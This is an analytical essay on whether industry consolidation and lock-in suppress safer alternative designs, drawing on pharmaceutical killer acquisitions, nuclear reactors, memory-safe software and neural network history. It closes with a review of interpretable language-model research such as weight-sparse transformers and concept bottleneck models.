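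### Drug projects that stopped after a purchase

In the early 2000s the drug company Questcor had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug, which treats a rare and serious condition in infants. Synacthen, another company's synthetic version, later went into development for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it.

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) define a killer acquisition as a purchase made to end a competing project. To find out how common such purchases are, they followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. Their database recorded a project's development events, such as a new clinical trial or patent application, even after the project changed owners. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same disease that worked in the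 same way.

The study compares how activity changed after a purchase in overlapping and non-overlapping projects. In a given year after the purchase, about 17.5 percent of the non-overlapping projects showed some development, compared with 13.4 percent of the overlapping ones, a rate 23.4 percent lower. If large companies cut back everything they buy regardless of overlap, activity should fall equally in both groups.

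Cunningham and colleagues found the drop only where two or fewer competing drugs were already on sale, although the difference between those markets and more crowded ones is not very precise. A buyer that already knows the biology might recognise a hopeless drug sooner, but that should produce a drop in every market. The overlapping projects had also not been slowing down before the purchase. Buyers made little use of the acquired firms' inventors. Only 22 percent joined the buyer, and they filed 30 percent fewer patents than before.

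Deal prices provide further evidence. Companies usually had to notify the American authorities of deals above a certain price. Of the projects bought for just under that price, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent of those bought for just over it. The researchers found no such difference around a lower price chosen for comparison.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how common killer acquisitions are. If these acquisitions end all development, and projects from other overlapping acquisitions are developed at the normal rate of 17.5 percent, then killer acquisitions must make up 23.4 percent of overlapping acquisitions to bring the average down to 13.4 percent. Since 22.7 percent of all acquisitions overlap, about 5.3 percent of the total are killer acquisitions. A different assumption about the normal rate gives 7.4 percent. Cunningham and colleagues consider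 these estimates conservative, but even if the true share were twice as high, most acquisitions would have other motives.

The main weakness is that the researchers usually had to infer from a lack of further activity that a project had ended. Companies reported ending only 14 percent of the projects. The researchers also inferred the buyers' motives from the overall pattern.

Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, tried to judge individual deals. They started with 6,315 pharmaceutical deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research agreements as well as mergers. Public information described the scope of 3,193 of them, and 240 involved closely competing projects. After 89 of the 240, a competing project stopped with no clear technical or safety reason. Development of at least one overlapping drug stopped after 183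 of the 240, according to *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, so about half of those 183 cases were unexplained.

Many drug projects fail regardless of who owns them, so the 89 cases are candidates for investigation, not confirmed killer acquisitions. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that investigators usually can't tell from public sources alone whether a deal was a killer acquisition, and need the companies' internal documents.

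### Patenting after mergers

Mergers between large drug companies affect many projects at once, so researchers have mostly studied them through patents. In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) examined mergers between competing drug companies in Europe, using the European Commission's merger reports to identify the markets and rivals. They matched the merged companies and their rivals with similar firms unaffected by mergers, then compared how patenting changed in each group. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, a later review by Haucap and Stiebale (2023), reports that within four years patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merged companies and by 25 percent at their rivals.

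In D'Annunzio and colleagues' model, rivals have a stronger incentive to innovate after a merger, so the fall among them is surprising. It may have happened because rivals faced less competitive pressure, or because the whole field had become less promising. Companies may merge because they are short of new ideas, and their rivals would be short of ideas too. Matching firms on their past records can't entirely rule out this second explanation.

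Patenting fell mainly in technical fields where both merging companies had been active. Reduced competition could explain this, but so could an end to duplicated work. If two companies each file 50 patents on similar compounds and the merged company files 60, the total falls by 40 percent, even though the merged company may still be pursuing every approach. In Letina's terms, a fall in patents can reflect less variety, less duplication, or both.

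Haucap and Stiebale report that the vast majority of studies of past mergers between competitors find large negative effects on innovation. But results can depend heavily on the method, as two studies of the hard-disk industry show. Bennato and co-authors found more innovation after the industry shrank from five firms to three, though results for individual firms were mixed. Igami and Uetake, using data from 1996 to 2016, found that the incentive to innovate rises steeply with the first few competitors and then levels off, and that losing a competitor never increases that incentive.

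The two studies address different questions. A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of anything besides the mergers that changed in those years, such as growing pressure from flash memory. Igami and Uetake instead estimated an economic model and used it to simulate the industry with different numbers of firms, so their result depends on how accurate the model is. I put more weight on the general pattern across industries than on either result.

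### More innovation under foreign owners

Das and colleagues point to an exception. María Guadalupe, Olga Kuzmina and Catherine Thomas (2012) studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006 and found that firms innovated more after a multinational bought them. Foreign buyers tended to choose firms that were already productive, so a simple comparison would have overstated the effect of the acquisitions. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the independent firms that most resembled the acquired ones.

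After being acquired, firms introduced more new products and processes, bought new machinery and changed how they organised work. Access to the parent company's markets was an important reason. Haucap and Stiebale explain that larger sales make it easier to recover the fixed cost of an improvement.

The firms reported these innovations in a survey, and many were technologies that the foreign parent already used. A Spanish factory that adopts its parent's production method counts as innovating by this measure, but the industry may now use one method fewer. The study is good evidence that a purchase can raise a firm's efficiency, but much weaker evidence that purchases preserve variety.

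### Forced licensing and break-ups

If consolidation suppresses research, undoing it should bring some research back. In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly whose laboratories had invented the transistor. A 1956 settlement did not break up the company but required it to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, for free.

Martin Watzinger and co-authors (2020) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technical field that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit. Citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, according to an early version of the study, and young and small companies contributed much of the increase.

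All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with free access to Bell's patents had hardly anyone to sell to. The evidence is weaker because the settlement also barred Bell from most other businesses, and some companies may have entered those markets because Bell had to stay out, regardless of what the patents cost. Citations also measure how many inventors built on Bell's ideas, which is a poor guide to how many tried something different.

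The US government broke up the Bell System in 1984. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that American telecommunications patents then increased in number and diversity, mostly because of companies that had never belonged to Bell. Few studies measure diversity directly, so this one is closely relevant to the question for AI. However, computing and electronics were also changing quickly in the 1980s, so the break-up may not explain all of the increase.

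The break-up of IG Farben is a cleaner test because technical trends in particular branches of chemistry had little influence on it. The company had dominated German chemicals, and the Allies divided it into several successors after the Second World War, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, because it had been essential to the German war economy.

Felix Poege (2022) compared technical fields where the break-up of IG Farben reduced concentration with fields where it made less difference. Patenting rose strongly where concentration fell, mainly among German firms with no connection to IG Farben. The successors also patented more, and each became more specialised. Several specialised companies can together work on as wide a range of technologies as one broad company did, so the variety within each firm is a poor guide to variety across the industry. The findings are less certain because war damage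 and the division of Germany could have affected some branches of chemistry more than others.

### Experienced firms and new technologies

Mergers and break-ups change who owns the research. Lensman, who models lock-in as a result of accumulated expertise, looked for signs of that expertise in American patents from 1980 to 2021. The data cover about 1.66 million patents from 568 public companies. To measure a company's experience, Lensman added up its past patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often and less to older ones. The results support three claims.

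Firms build on their own earlier work. At the same level of research spending, a company with 10 percent more accumulated patents files about 7 percent more new ones.

Second, much of this expertise is specific to a particular technology. Lensman used a list of 1,148 new technologies that other researchers had compiled by searching patents for two-word phrases absent from older English. Having 10 percent more patents in one of these technologies goes with 3 to 5 percent more new patents in it, depending on the statistical method. Having 10 percent more patents in general goes with 0.7 to 3.5 percent more, a smaller effect than the technology-specific one under both methods.

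The third claim, that experienced companies patent less in a new technology when it appears, matters most for AI. Lensman compares a company at the 80th percentile of experience with one at the 20th, whose patent record is about a fortieth as large by the reported figures. In the ten years after a technology appears, the more experienced company files 23 percent fewer patents in it. The technology's share of that company's patents is also 0.86 percentage points lower, a large difference compared with the average share of 1.45 percent.

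The gap in the number of patents shrinks as the technology matures and disappears after about ten years, but the gap in the technology's share of a company's patents lasts longer. Experienced companies therefore tend to enter the field late, after others have shown that the technology works.

These are correlations, and the list of new technologies is rough. Its ten largest entries include "thermometer" and "heat treating", neither of which was new in the 1980s. The sample also leaves out private start-ups. More importantly, the patent data link experience to slowness in changing direction, but they weren't used to test whether concentration makes this worse. Ten experienced companies could be just as reluctant as two. The link between reluctance and concentration comes from Lensman's model.

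### The vaccine makers that passed on mRNA

Lensman's main historical example is the mRNA vaccine. A conventional vaccine trains the immune system with a weakened germ or one of its proteins, which the manufacturer grows in a laboratory. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the patient's own cells use to make the protein. The two methods use largely separate knowledge. Only about 3 percent of the citations in mRNA patents go to patents on conventional vaccines, and only 1 percent of the citations in conventional vaccine patents go to mRNA patents.

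Early experiments in the 1990s suggested that mRNA could treat disease, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman solved the last major technical problem. Weissman expected the phone to ring, but nobody called. According to a history by Elie Dolgin that Lensman quotes, nearly every vaccine company that had considered mRNA invested elsewhere. Universities and research institutes did much of the early work. Between 1999 and 2018, four young companies, including Moderna and BioNTech, accounted for far more mRNA patents, weighted by citations, than the 20 largest drug companies combined.

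The large companies were not obviously protecting their sales. Developers of mRNA treatments often targeted diseases with no good vaccine or treatment, such as HIV and some cancers, where a new product would have little to replace. Lensman argues that the large companies had better uses for their existing expertise. Several of them began developing mRNA treatments after the Covid-19 vaccines succeeded, which matches their late arrival in the patent data.

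The example shows that a technology can survive rejection by almost every leading company if someone else can pay for the work. But Lensman chose the four young companies with hindsight, because their founders had played key roles in mRNA, and a similar history of a technology that failed would make the large companies look wise. A large company also helped at the end, when BioNTech developed its Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer. Lensman suggests that the vaccines might not have existed if the large companies had controlled more of the industry's research money, which is plausible, but one case can't establish it.

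### What carries over to AI

Drug research is easy to track because each molecule is a separate project with its own trials and patents. An AI company can test an unusual design for a month, drop it, and reuse the staff, chips and most of the code without leaving a public record. Cunningham and colleagues list weaker patent protection, the value of skilled staff and the shortage of data as obstacles to repeating their study in the technology industry.

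These differences change the likely effects as well as the quality of the evidence. A company that buys a drug patent can stop everyone else from making that drug, but a company that buys an AI lab usually can't stop others from rebuilding an architecture the lab has already published. It can still keep the lab's unpublished work to itself. In licence-and-hire deals, the researchers are much of what the buyer pays for, so a design is more likely to survive inside the buyer than a purchased drug is, even if the start-up's product disappears.

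The drug results also suggest that killer acquisitions should be rare while many companies sell similar models. They would become a greater danger if the market shrank to two or three sellers, as the hard-disk simulations also suggest.

Forced sharing of patents would probably do less for AI than it did for electronics in the 1950s, because newcomers who want to test a design at scale lack computing power and practical knowledge, not access to patents. Their position is closer to that of Bell's competitors in telecommunications, where the 1956 settlement failed because those companies received the patents but not the customers they also needed.

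Lensman's patent evidence may apply best to AI, because it doesn't depend on a merger and covers many industries. It gives some reason to expect leading AI companies to be slow to pursue designs that make their experience less useful, but to adopt them once a smaller company shows they work. Whether a smaller company can do so depends on how much an early demonstration costs. Moderna and BioNTech could test their method on one disease at a time, while a new general-purpose architecture may have to compete with the leading models at everything they do.

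None of these studies measured whether the abandoned research would have led to something safer. Patent counts do not distinguish less toxic pesticides from more toxic ones. Counts of dropped drugs do not measure lost safety improvements either, because companies drop some drugs for being dangerous. Buccirossi and colleagues excluded drugs dropped for a clear safety reason, but the remaining dropped drugs were not necessarily safer than the ones they would have competed with. Finding out would take large clinical trials, which drugs dropped early never reach.

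## Historical cases where a safer design lost or survived

A few older technologies have a long enough history that we can compare the winning design with its rivals. For each, we consider whether a safer alternative existed, why it lost, whether consolidation played a part, and whether the alternative could return later.

### How light water reactors got ahead

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and fast particles called neutrons. Most designs use a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. A light water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Competing designs include reactors moderated by graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) and reactors cooled by gas or liquid sodium.

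Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses Arthur's model of lock-in to explain why light water reactors came to dominate. In the early 1950s, no design was clearly best. Cowan cites a 1954 summary of cost studies that estimated the cost of electricity from the two main kinds of light water reactor at 6.4 and 6.8 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent). The estimate was 6.5 mills for a fast breeder, which uses unslowed neutrons, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. According to the summary, even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

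The US Navy settled the choice of reactor design to suit its submarines. It wanted an engine that needed no air, and it cared much more about size and reliability than about cheap electricity. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, chose pressurised water. The navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf, but John Lindberg writes in NEI Magazine that it was less reliable.

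The first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew out of this work. Rickover had wanted to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier and offered a power station as a fallback. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body in charge of nuclear research, wanted more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. The navy's two main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

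Experience made each new plant cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. After only two light water plants, the next one would therefore have cost roughly 15 percent less than a rival design that was just as good on paper.

Westinghouse and General Electric then offered electricity companies turnkey contracts, which fixed the price before construction and made the manufacturer pay for any overrun. For its Oyster Creek plant, announced in 1963, General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills, 60 percent below the Atomic Energy Commission's figure of a year earlier. American companies ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. Buyers relied more on promises than on experience. In 1968 the largest light water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts,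 while the average reactor ordered that year was meant to produce 926.

Europe followed the United States in adopting light water reactors. American subsidies there covered only reactor types already tested in the United States, which favoured Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. France gave up its own gas-cooled graphite design. Cowan notes that Europe's switch reassured American buyers, whose orders in turn reassured the Europeans. Canada kept building heavy water reactors, which up to 1987 had a better average operating record than light water ones. They survived because a state-owned developer and a large public electricity company kept supporting them.

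The first push came from a government buyer that wanted a submarine engine, and no merger caused what followed. The design would have had the same head start in an industry of twenty small manufacturers. Market power mattered later, because two large companies could afford to sell plants at a loss until the orders came in. One large early customer can evidently narrow a search as much as a merger can, even if it doesn't intend to choose a design for anyone else.

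### Were the other reactors safer?

Cowan judged light water inferior in overall value. The paper defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the survivor, so cost and reliability count as well as safety.

*“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021), a report from the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found little evidence that reactors cooled by something other than water would be much safer. Sodium, one such coolant, can burn on contact with air or water. If it boils in a large sodium-cooled reactor, the power usually rises, which heats the fuel further. The graphite reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a similar flaw. In a light water reactor, losing the water also removes the moderator, so the chain reaction slows.

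Supporters of molten salt reactors point out that the fuel can't melt because it is already liquid. Lyman replies that if cooling stops, the hot fuel can destroy the reactor within minutes, and that the fuel gives off radioactive gases even in normal operation.

Lyman reached no verdict on gas-cooled reactors, which have the best claim to be safer. Their fuel consists of tiny grains of uranium, each coated in several layers that hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. Designers rely on these layers instead of the leak-tight building that surrounds a light water reactor, so there would be less to stop a release if the fuel got hotter than expected or was badly made. One fuel test in Idaho had to end early because too much radioactive material was escaping.

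Lyman's group has often criticised the nuclear industry, and the ratings are qualitative. But the National Research Council, a more neutral body, had much the same difficulty when it compared ten designs for the US government in *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992). It could not make a meaningful quantitative comparison of their safety, because many of the designs existed mainly on paper and much of the information came from companies that wanted to sell them. The Council's committee thought that the new plants would be safer than existing ones if they met their design goals, but warned that passive safety features, which use gravity or natural circulation instead of pumps, don't guarantee a safer plant. The supplier of a gas-cooled design reported that no chain of events leading to fuel failure had a probability above one in 100 million a year, but the committee was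 not convinced that the reactor could do without a containment building.

Both reviews lacked enough operating experience with the alternatives to light water reactors. Light water reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years, far more than their rivals. Lock-in therefore keeps an alternative small and prevents it from building up the record that would show whether it is safer.

Meanwhile, a safety feature can remain in use even after the design that made it famous loses. The light water reactor, the dominant design, adopted some of the features that made its rivals attractive. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, has passive cooling, and Lyman argues that light water reactors could adopt nearly all the innovations that other designs promise.

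### The return of the other reactors

Lindberg describes three ways out of lock-in, drawn from earlier work by Cowan and Staffan Hultén: a crisis in the existing technology, new regulation, and a niche market where the alternative can be shown to work. Lindberg doubts that a crisis would help other reactor designs, because people who lose confidence in light-water reactors may give up nuclear power altogether.

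Some alternatives are now returning, with government help. In March, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) announced a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reports that this was the first approval of a commercial non-light-water reactor in more than 40 years, and that construction began in April. Patel (2026), in *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*, describes a small test reactor, built under another government programme, that has sustained a chain reaction with the layered fuel of gas-cooled designs.

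In November the commission approved a gas-cooled plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third permit for an advanced reactor this year by NRC's (2026) count. The plant is a good example of the niche route because it would supply Dow with high-temperature steam as well as electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the plant's safety features should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. Dow has not yet decided whether to build it.

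The Department of Energy chose both the Wyoming and the Texas designs in 2020 and agreed to pay half the cost, which it put at up to $3.2 billion each. The sodium-cooled plant is further ahead, although Lyman finds many safety problems in such reactors that light water reactors don't have. Evidently, a wider range of designs can return without the safest one being the furthest ahead.

### The keyboard that may not have been better

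In 1985 the economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. August Dvorak had patented another layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on it sped up enough to recover the cost of training within about ten days. QWERTY survived because employers bought the keyboards typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY.

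Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence in 1990 and found that the navy's study compared its two groups of typists unfairly. They also found that Dvorak, who served in the navy as an expert on efficient working, had probably been involved in the study. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's layout. That study had critics too, so it remains somewhat uncertain which keyboard is better, but any advantage was probably much smaller than David implied.

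Economists repeated the story for years without checking who had run the tests. Claims about neglected AI designs should be checked the same way, because the people who know an unusual architecture best are usually those who built it.

### Memory-safe software

Software allows a much clearer comparison than reactors or keyboards, because the safety property is precise and engineers can count the failures. Programs written in C and C++ can mistakenly read or write outside the block of memory that holds their data, or keep using a block after releasing it. Attackers use these errors to steal data or take control of a computer.

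The Heartbleed bug, discovered in 2014, was a memory error in OpenSSL, software that many websites used for encryption. Anyone could send a server a very short message, state that it was 64 kilobytes long and ask for it back. The server returned the message together with whatever lay next to it in memory, which sometimes included passwords. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Google found about the same share among the serious security bugs in its Chrome browser.

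A memory-safe language prevents most of these errors. It checks each access to a list against the list's length, and it stops a program from using memory it has given up. The idea is older than C. In the 1960s, Tony Hoare's team at the British firm Elliott Brothers wrote an Algol compiler, which translated Algol code into machine instructions. The compiler added a check to every list access. The firm offered customers a way to turn the checks off for speed, but they declined.

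C left out runtime safety checks, which made programs small and fast on the weak computers of the 1970s. Bell Labs developed both C and the Unix operating system. Because a 1956 antitrust settlement kept Bell out of the computer business, it licensed Unix cheaply to universities, where a generation of programmers learned C. Consolidation therefore doesn't explain why the less safe language won. If anything, the restriction on Bell's monopoly helped C spread.

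Memory-safe languages did well elsewhere. Java, released in 1995, became a standard choice for business software. But Java relies on a garbage collector, which finds unused memory and frees it. This takes extra memory and can cause pauses, so developers of operating systems and browsers stayed with C and C++. They also had decades of working code they did not want to rewrite, and software companies rarely paid for the harm their bugs did to users.

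Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, removed the need for a garbage collector. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast the owner. Most checks happen before the program runs, so they slow it down only slightly. Programmers can switch off some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", so reviewers can concentrate on a small part of the code.

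Google reports that memory errors fell from 76 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025. It achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving the old code alone. Code becomes safer with age as people find and fix its bugs, and Google found that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

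In November 2025 Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in some 5 million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But the gap is several thousandfold, so Rust's true rate could be much higher than estimated and still be far below that of C and C++. Google also rolled back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewed them faster. Rust therefore sacrificed little or no capability once programmers had learned it, which probably encouraged its adoption as much as the security figures did.

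Government pressure to use memory-safe languages came late. The US National Security Agency recommended them in 2022 and the White House in 2024, by which time several large companies were already switching to them.

Large companies also kept Rust alive. It began as one programmer's side project at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla paid for its early development. In 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust or used it heavily. The next year Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla set up a foundation to support it. Consistent with Vipra and Korinek's argument, a company with billions of users bears more of the harm from its own insecure code than a small one does.

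### CHERI and the cost of changing hardware

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, makes existing C programs safer without rewriting them in another language. A C program finds its data with pointers, which are memory addresses. CHERI replaces each pointer with a longer one that also records where its block of memory starts and ends and what the program may do there. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tampers with the pointer. On a CHERI processor, the Heartbleed request would have stopped the server's program when it tried to read past the end of the block. The attacker could still have crashed the program but would have learned far less.

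Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. CHERI needs additional software to catch the use of freed memory. Existing programs need few changes. Researchers at Cambridge adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software by changing about 1,600 of them, or 0.026 percent.

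Despite these results, CHERI has spread much more slowly than Rust. Work on it began in 2010 with American defence money. A later British programme combined £70 million of public funds with a promised £117 million from industry, and the chip designer Arm produced a prototype in 2022. By 2025 a few small companies offered CHERI designs for simple devices, but no major maker of phone, laptop or server processors sold one. A programmer can add one Rust component to a C program and benefit at once, whereas a chip maker adopting CHERI has to change the processor, the operating system and the compiler together, before customers have any software that needs the new chip.

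Earlier attempts give chip makers another reason to hesitate. Intel's iAPX 432 of 1981 also enforced limits on memory access in hardware, and it failed largely because it was slow. Concentration among chip makers may add to the delay, since a few companies decide which processor designs nearly all computers use. But it also means one decision by Arm or Intel could bring the safer design to billions of devices.

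### How neural networks survived

Neural networks were themselves a neglected alternative for most of their history. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple perceptrons could not learn certain basic patterns, and interest collapsed. Most American money for AI came from one defence agency, which mainly supported a few laboratories working on symbolic methods. Neural networks revived in the 1980s, when researchers popularised a way to train networks with several layers, but lost favour again in the 1990s to methods that were easier to analyse and often worked better.

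Neural networks were never the safer option. When they finally overtook symbolic programs, AI systems became more capable but harder to inspect.

Companies helped keep the approach going. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun built a network that read handwritten numbers, and banks used it on a substantial share of American cheques. AT&T, the labs' parent company, split itself up in the mid-1990s. That break-up, rather than a merger, interrupted this unusual research by separating the researchers from the business that sold the machines.

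By the early 2000s many reviewers rejected papers on neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is partly publicly funded, started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others. Its budget was reportedly less than half a million dollars a year, so it cost at most about $4 million up to 2012, on top of the salaries universities already paid. The money went mainly on meetings, students and small experiments. The programme let a scattered group keep training new researchers, without whom the knowledge would have disappeared as older researchers retired.

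The test that persuaded the field was also cheap. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a photograph-labeling contest with a network trained for about six days on two video-game GPUs costing roughly $500 each. Their network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. The photographs were free to use and every entrant followed the same rules, so nobody had to take the researchers' word for the result. Within months Google bought the company that Hinton and the two students had formed for a reported $44 million.

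People tend to remember the neglected ideas that later succeeded, so those cases are a poor guide to the average neglected idea. Japan's government spent around $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on its Fifth Generation project, which built computers for logic programs. Those programs were far easier to inspect than neural networks. The funding kept the design in development for a decade and trained many researchers, but the project had no commercial success because ordinary computers soon became faster and cheaper.

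### When an idea needs a large test

Keeping a small research community together probably still costs a few million dollars a year at most, which a charity or public agency could easily afford. But a persuasive test has become far more expensive. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 would cost about $38 million at the rental price used earlier, or 38,000 times as much as the two GPUs used in 2012. For reactors, Lyman cites a Department of Energy estimate that a first commercial demonstration of a sodium- or gas-cooled design would cost about $4 billion and take 13 to 15 years.

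Neural networks also needed scale, but they could still succeed after a delay because the methods they had to beat improved slowly and used little computing power. They won the hardware lottery when video games made GPUs cheap. Cheaper chips could help a new architecture too, but they would also help transformers, which developers spend billions of dollars a year improving. The new architecture would therefore have to catch up with a design that keeps getting better. It would have a better chance in a niche, as mRNA vaccines did with one disease at a time, or as a component that works alongside existing systems, as Rust does.

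The amount of money an idea needs also depends on the kind of safety it offers. Rust's rules work the same way in a hundred-line program as in a million-line one, so a small team could show most of their value before any large company adopted the language. A reactor's behaviour in an accident depends on its size, its materials and how its parts work together, which is why two reviews 29 years apart could not settle the question on paper. An AI design whose safety follows from a proof may be able to survive on a small budget for a long time. If a design's safety depends instead on people being able to understand how the network works, a small model can only suggest whether they will, and somebody will have to pay for a large one.

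## Experiments on language models built to be easier to inspect

Several groups have trained language models whose inner workings are meant to be easier to understand. Some removed most of the connections inside the network, and one made every prediction pass through a list of named concepts. Other researchers have changed the form of a model's reasoning, which can make the model harder to inspect.

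### Transformers with most connections removed

A neural network consists largely of neurons, which each compute one number, and weights, which set how strongly one number affects another. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight has some effect. The network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several unrelated concepts, so following a single connection between neurons reveals little.

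*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained at OpenAI in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

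The models were small. Most had eight layers, processed 256 tokens at a time and were trained only on Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact ruined the model's performance on that task.

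The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit detects whether the current text is inside a list within a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure from the circuit is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram.

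Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly due to the hardware lottery, since GPUs gain little speed from zeros scattered through a model's weights. Gao and colleagues write that sparse models will probably never reach the frontier, but they hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier for GPT-4, GPT-3's original training run would cost about $600,000, so a sparse equivalent might cost $60 million to $600 million. Few organizations besides OpenAI could afford to spend that on pure research.

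Money may not be the only obstacle. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* points out that making a model larger improves the trade-off between capability and readability, but the team has had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team fully worked out only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. When leogao (2025) announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons.

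Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model wrote. The result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model, but it suggests that a company might use the design more cheaply by training a sparse companion to study only deception, say, and leaving its main model's architecture alone.

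### How much of a sparse model people can explain

OpenAI released its sparse models and code, so outsiders could test them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters. The researchers set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule describing those places, and the researchers checked the rule by restoring the weight only where it applied.

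Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002. The rule then recovers 80 percent of the weight's effect. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75 percent, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25 percent. The rule also can't apply to more than half of the text, which excludes rules that are true nearly everywhere.

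In the strictest version of the test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary transformer. However, the two models were trained on different data. Another researcher, Drori, trained a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same architecture on the same simple stories, which allows a fairer comparison. In that pair, 9.6 percent of the sparse model's weights passed, compared with 1.5 percent of the ordinary model's.

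Sparsity therefore seems to make a network much easier to inspect. But even in models too small to be useful, 85 to 90 percent of the working weights still lack a short explanation that passes the test. Counting the zeros as explained would raise the explained share to about 99 percent for OpenAI's model and 98 percent for Drori's, but only because most of the weights in each network are zero.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

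The start-up Guide Labs chose a design that reduces capability much less. The design builds on the concept bottleneck models of 2020, in which a network first scores its input on concepts named by people, then computes its answer from those scores. For example, a medical version might score an X-ray for bone spurs and narrowed joints before grading a patient's arthritis.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an 8-billion-parameter language model of this kind. Language involves too many concepts to label by hand, so the company trained software to tag text with about 33,000 of them and ran it on a trillion tokens. Most of Steerling is a diffusion model built from transformer layers. Just before the output, an extra layer splits the network's internal numbers into the 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 more that the model learns without labels during training, and a remainder.

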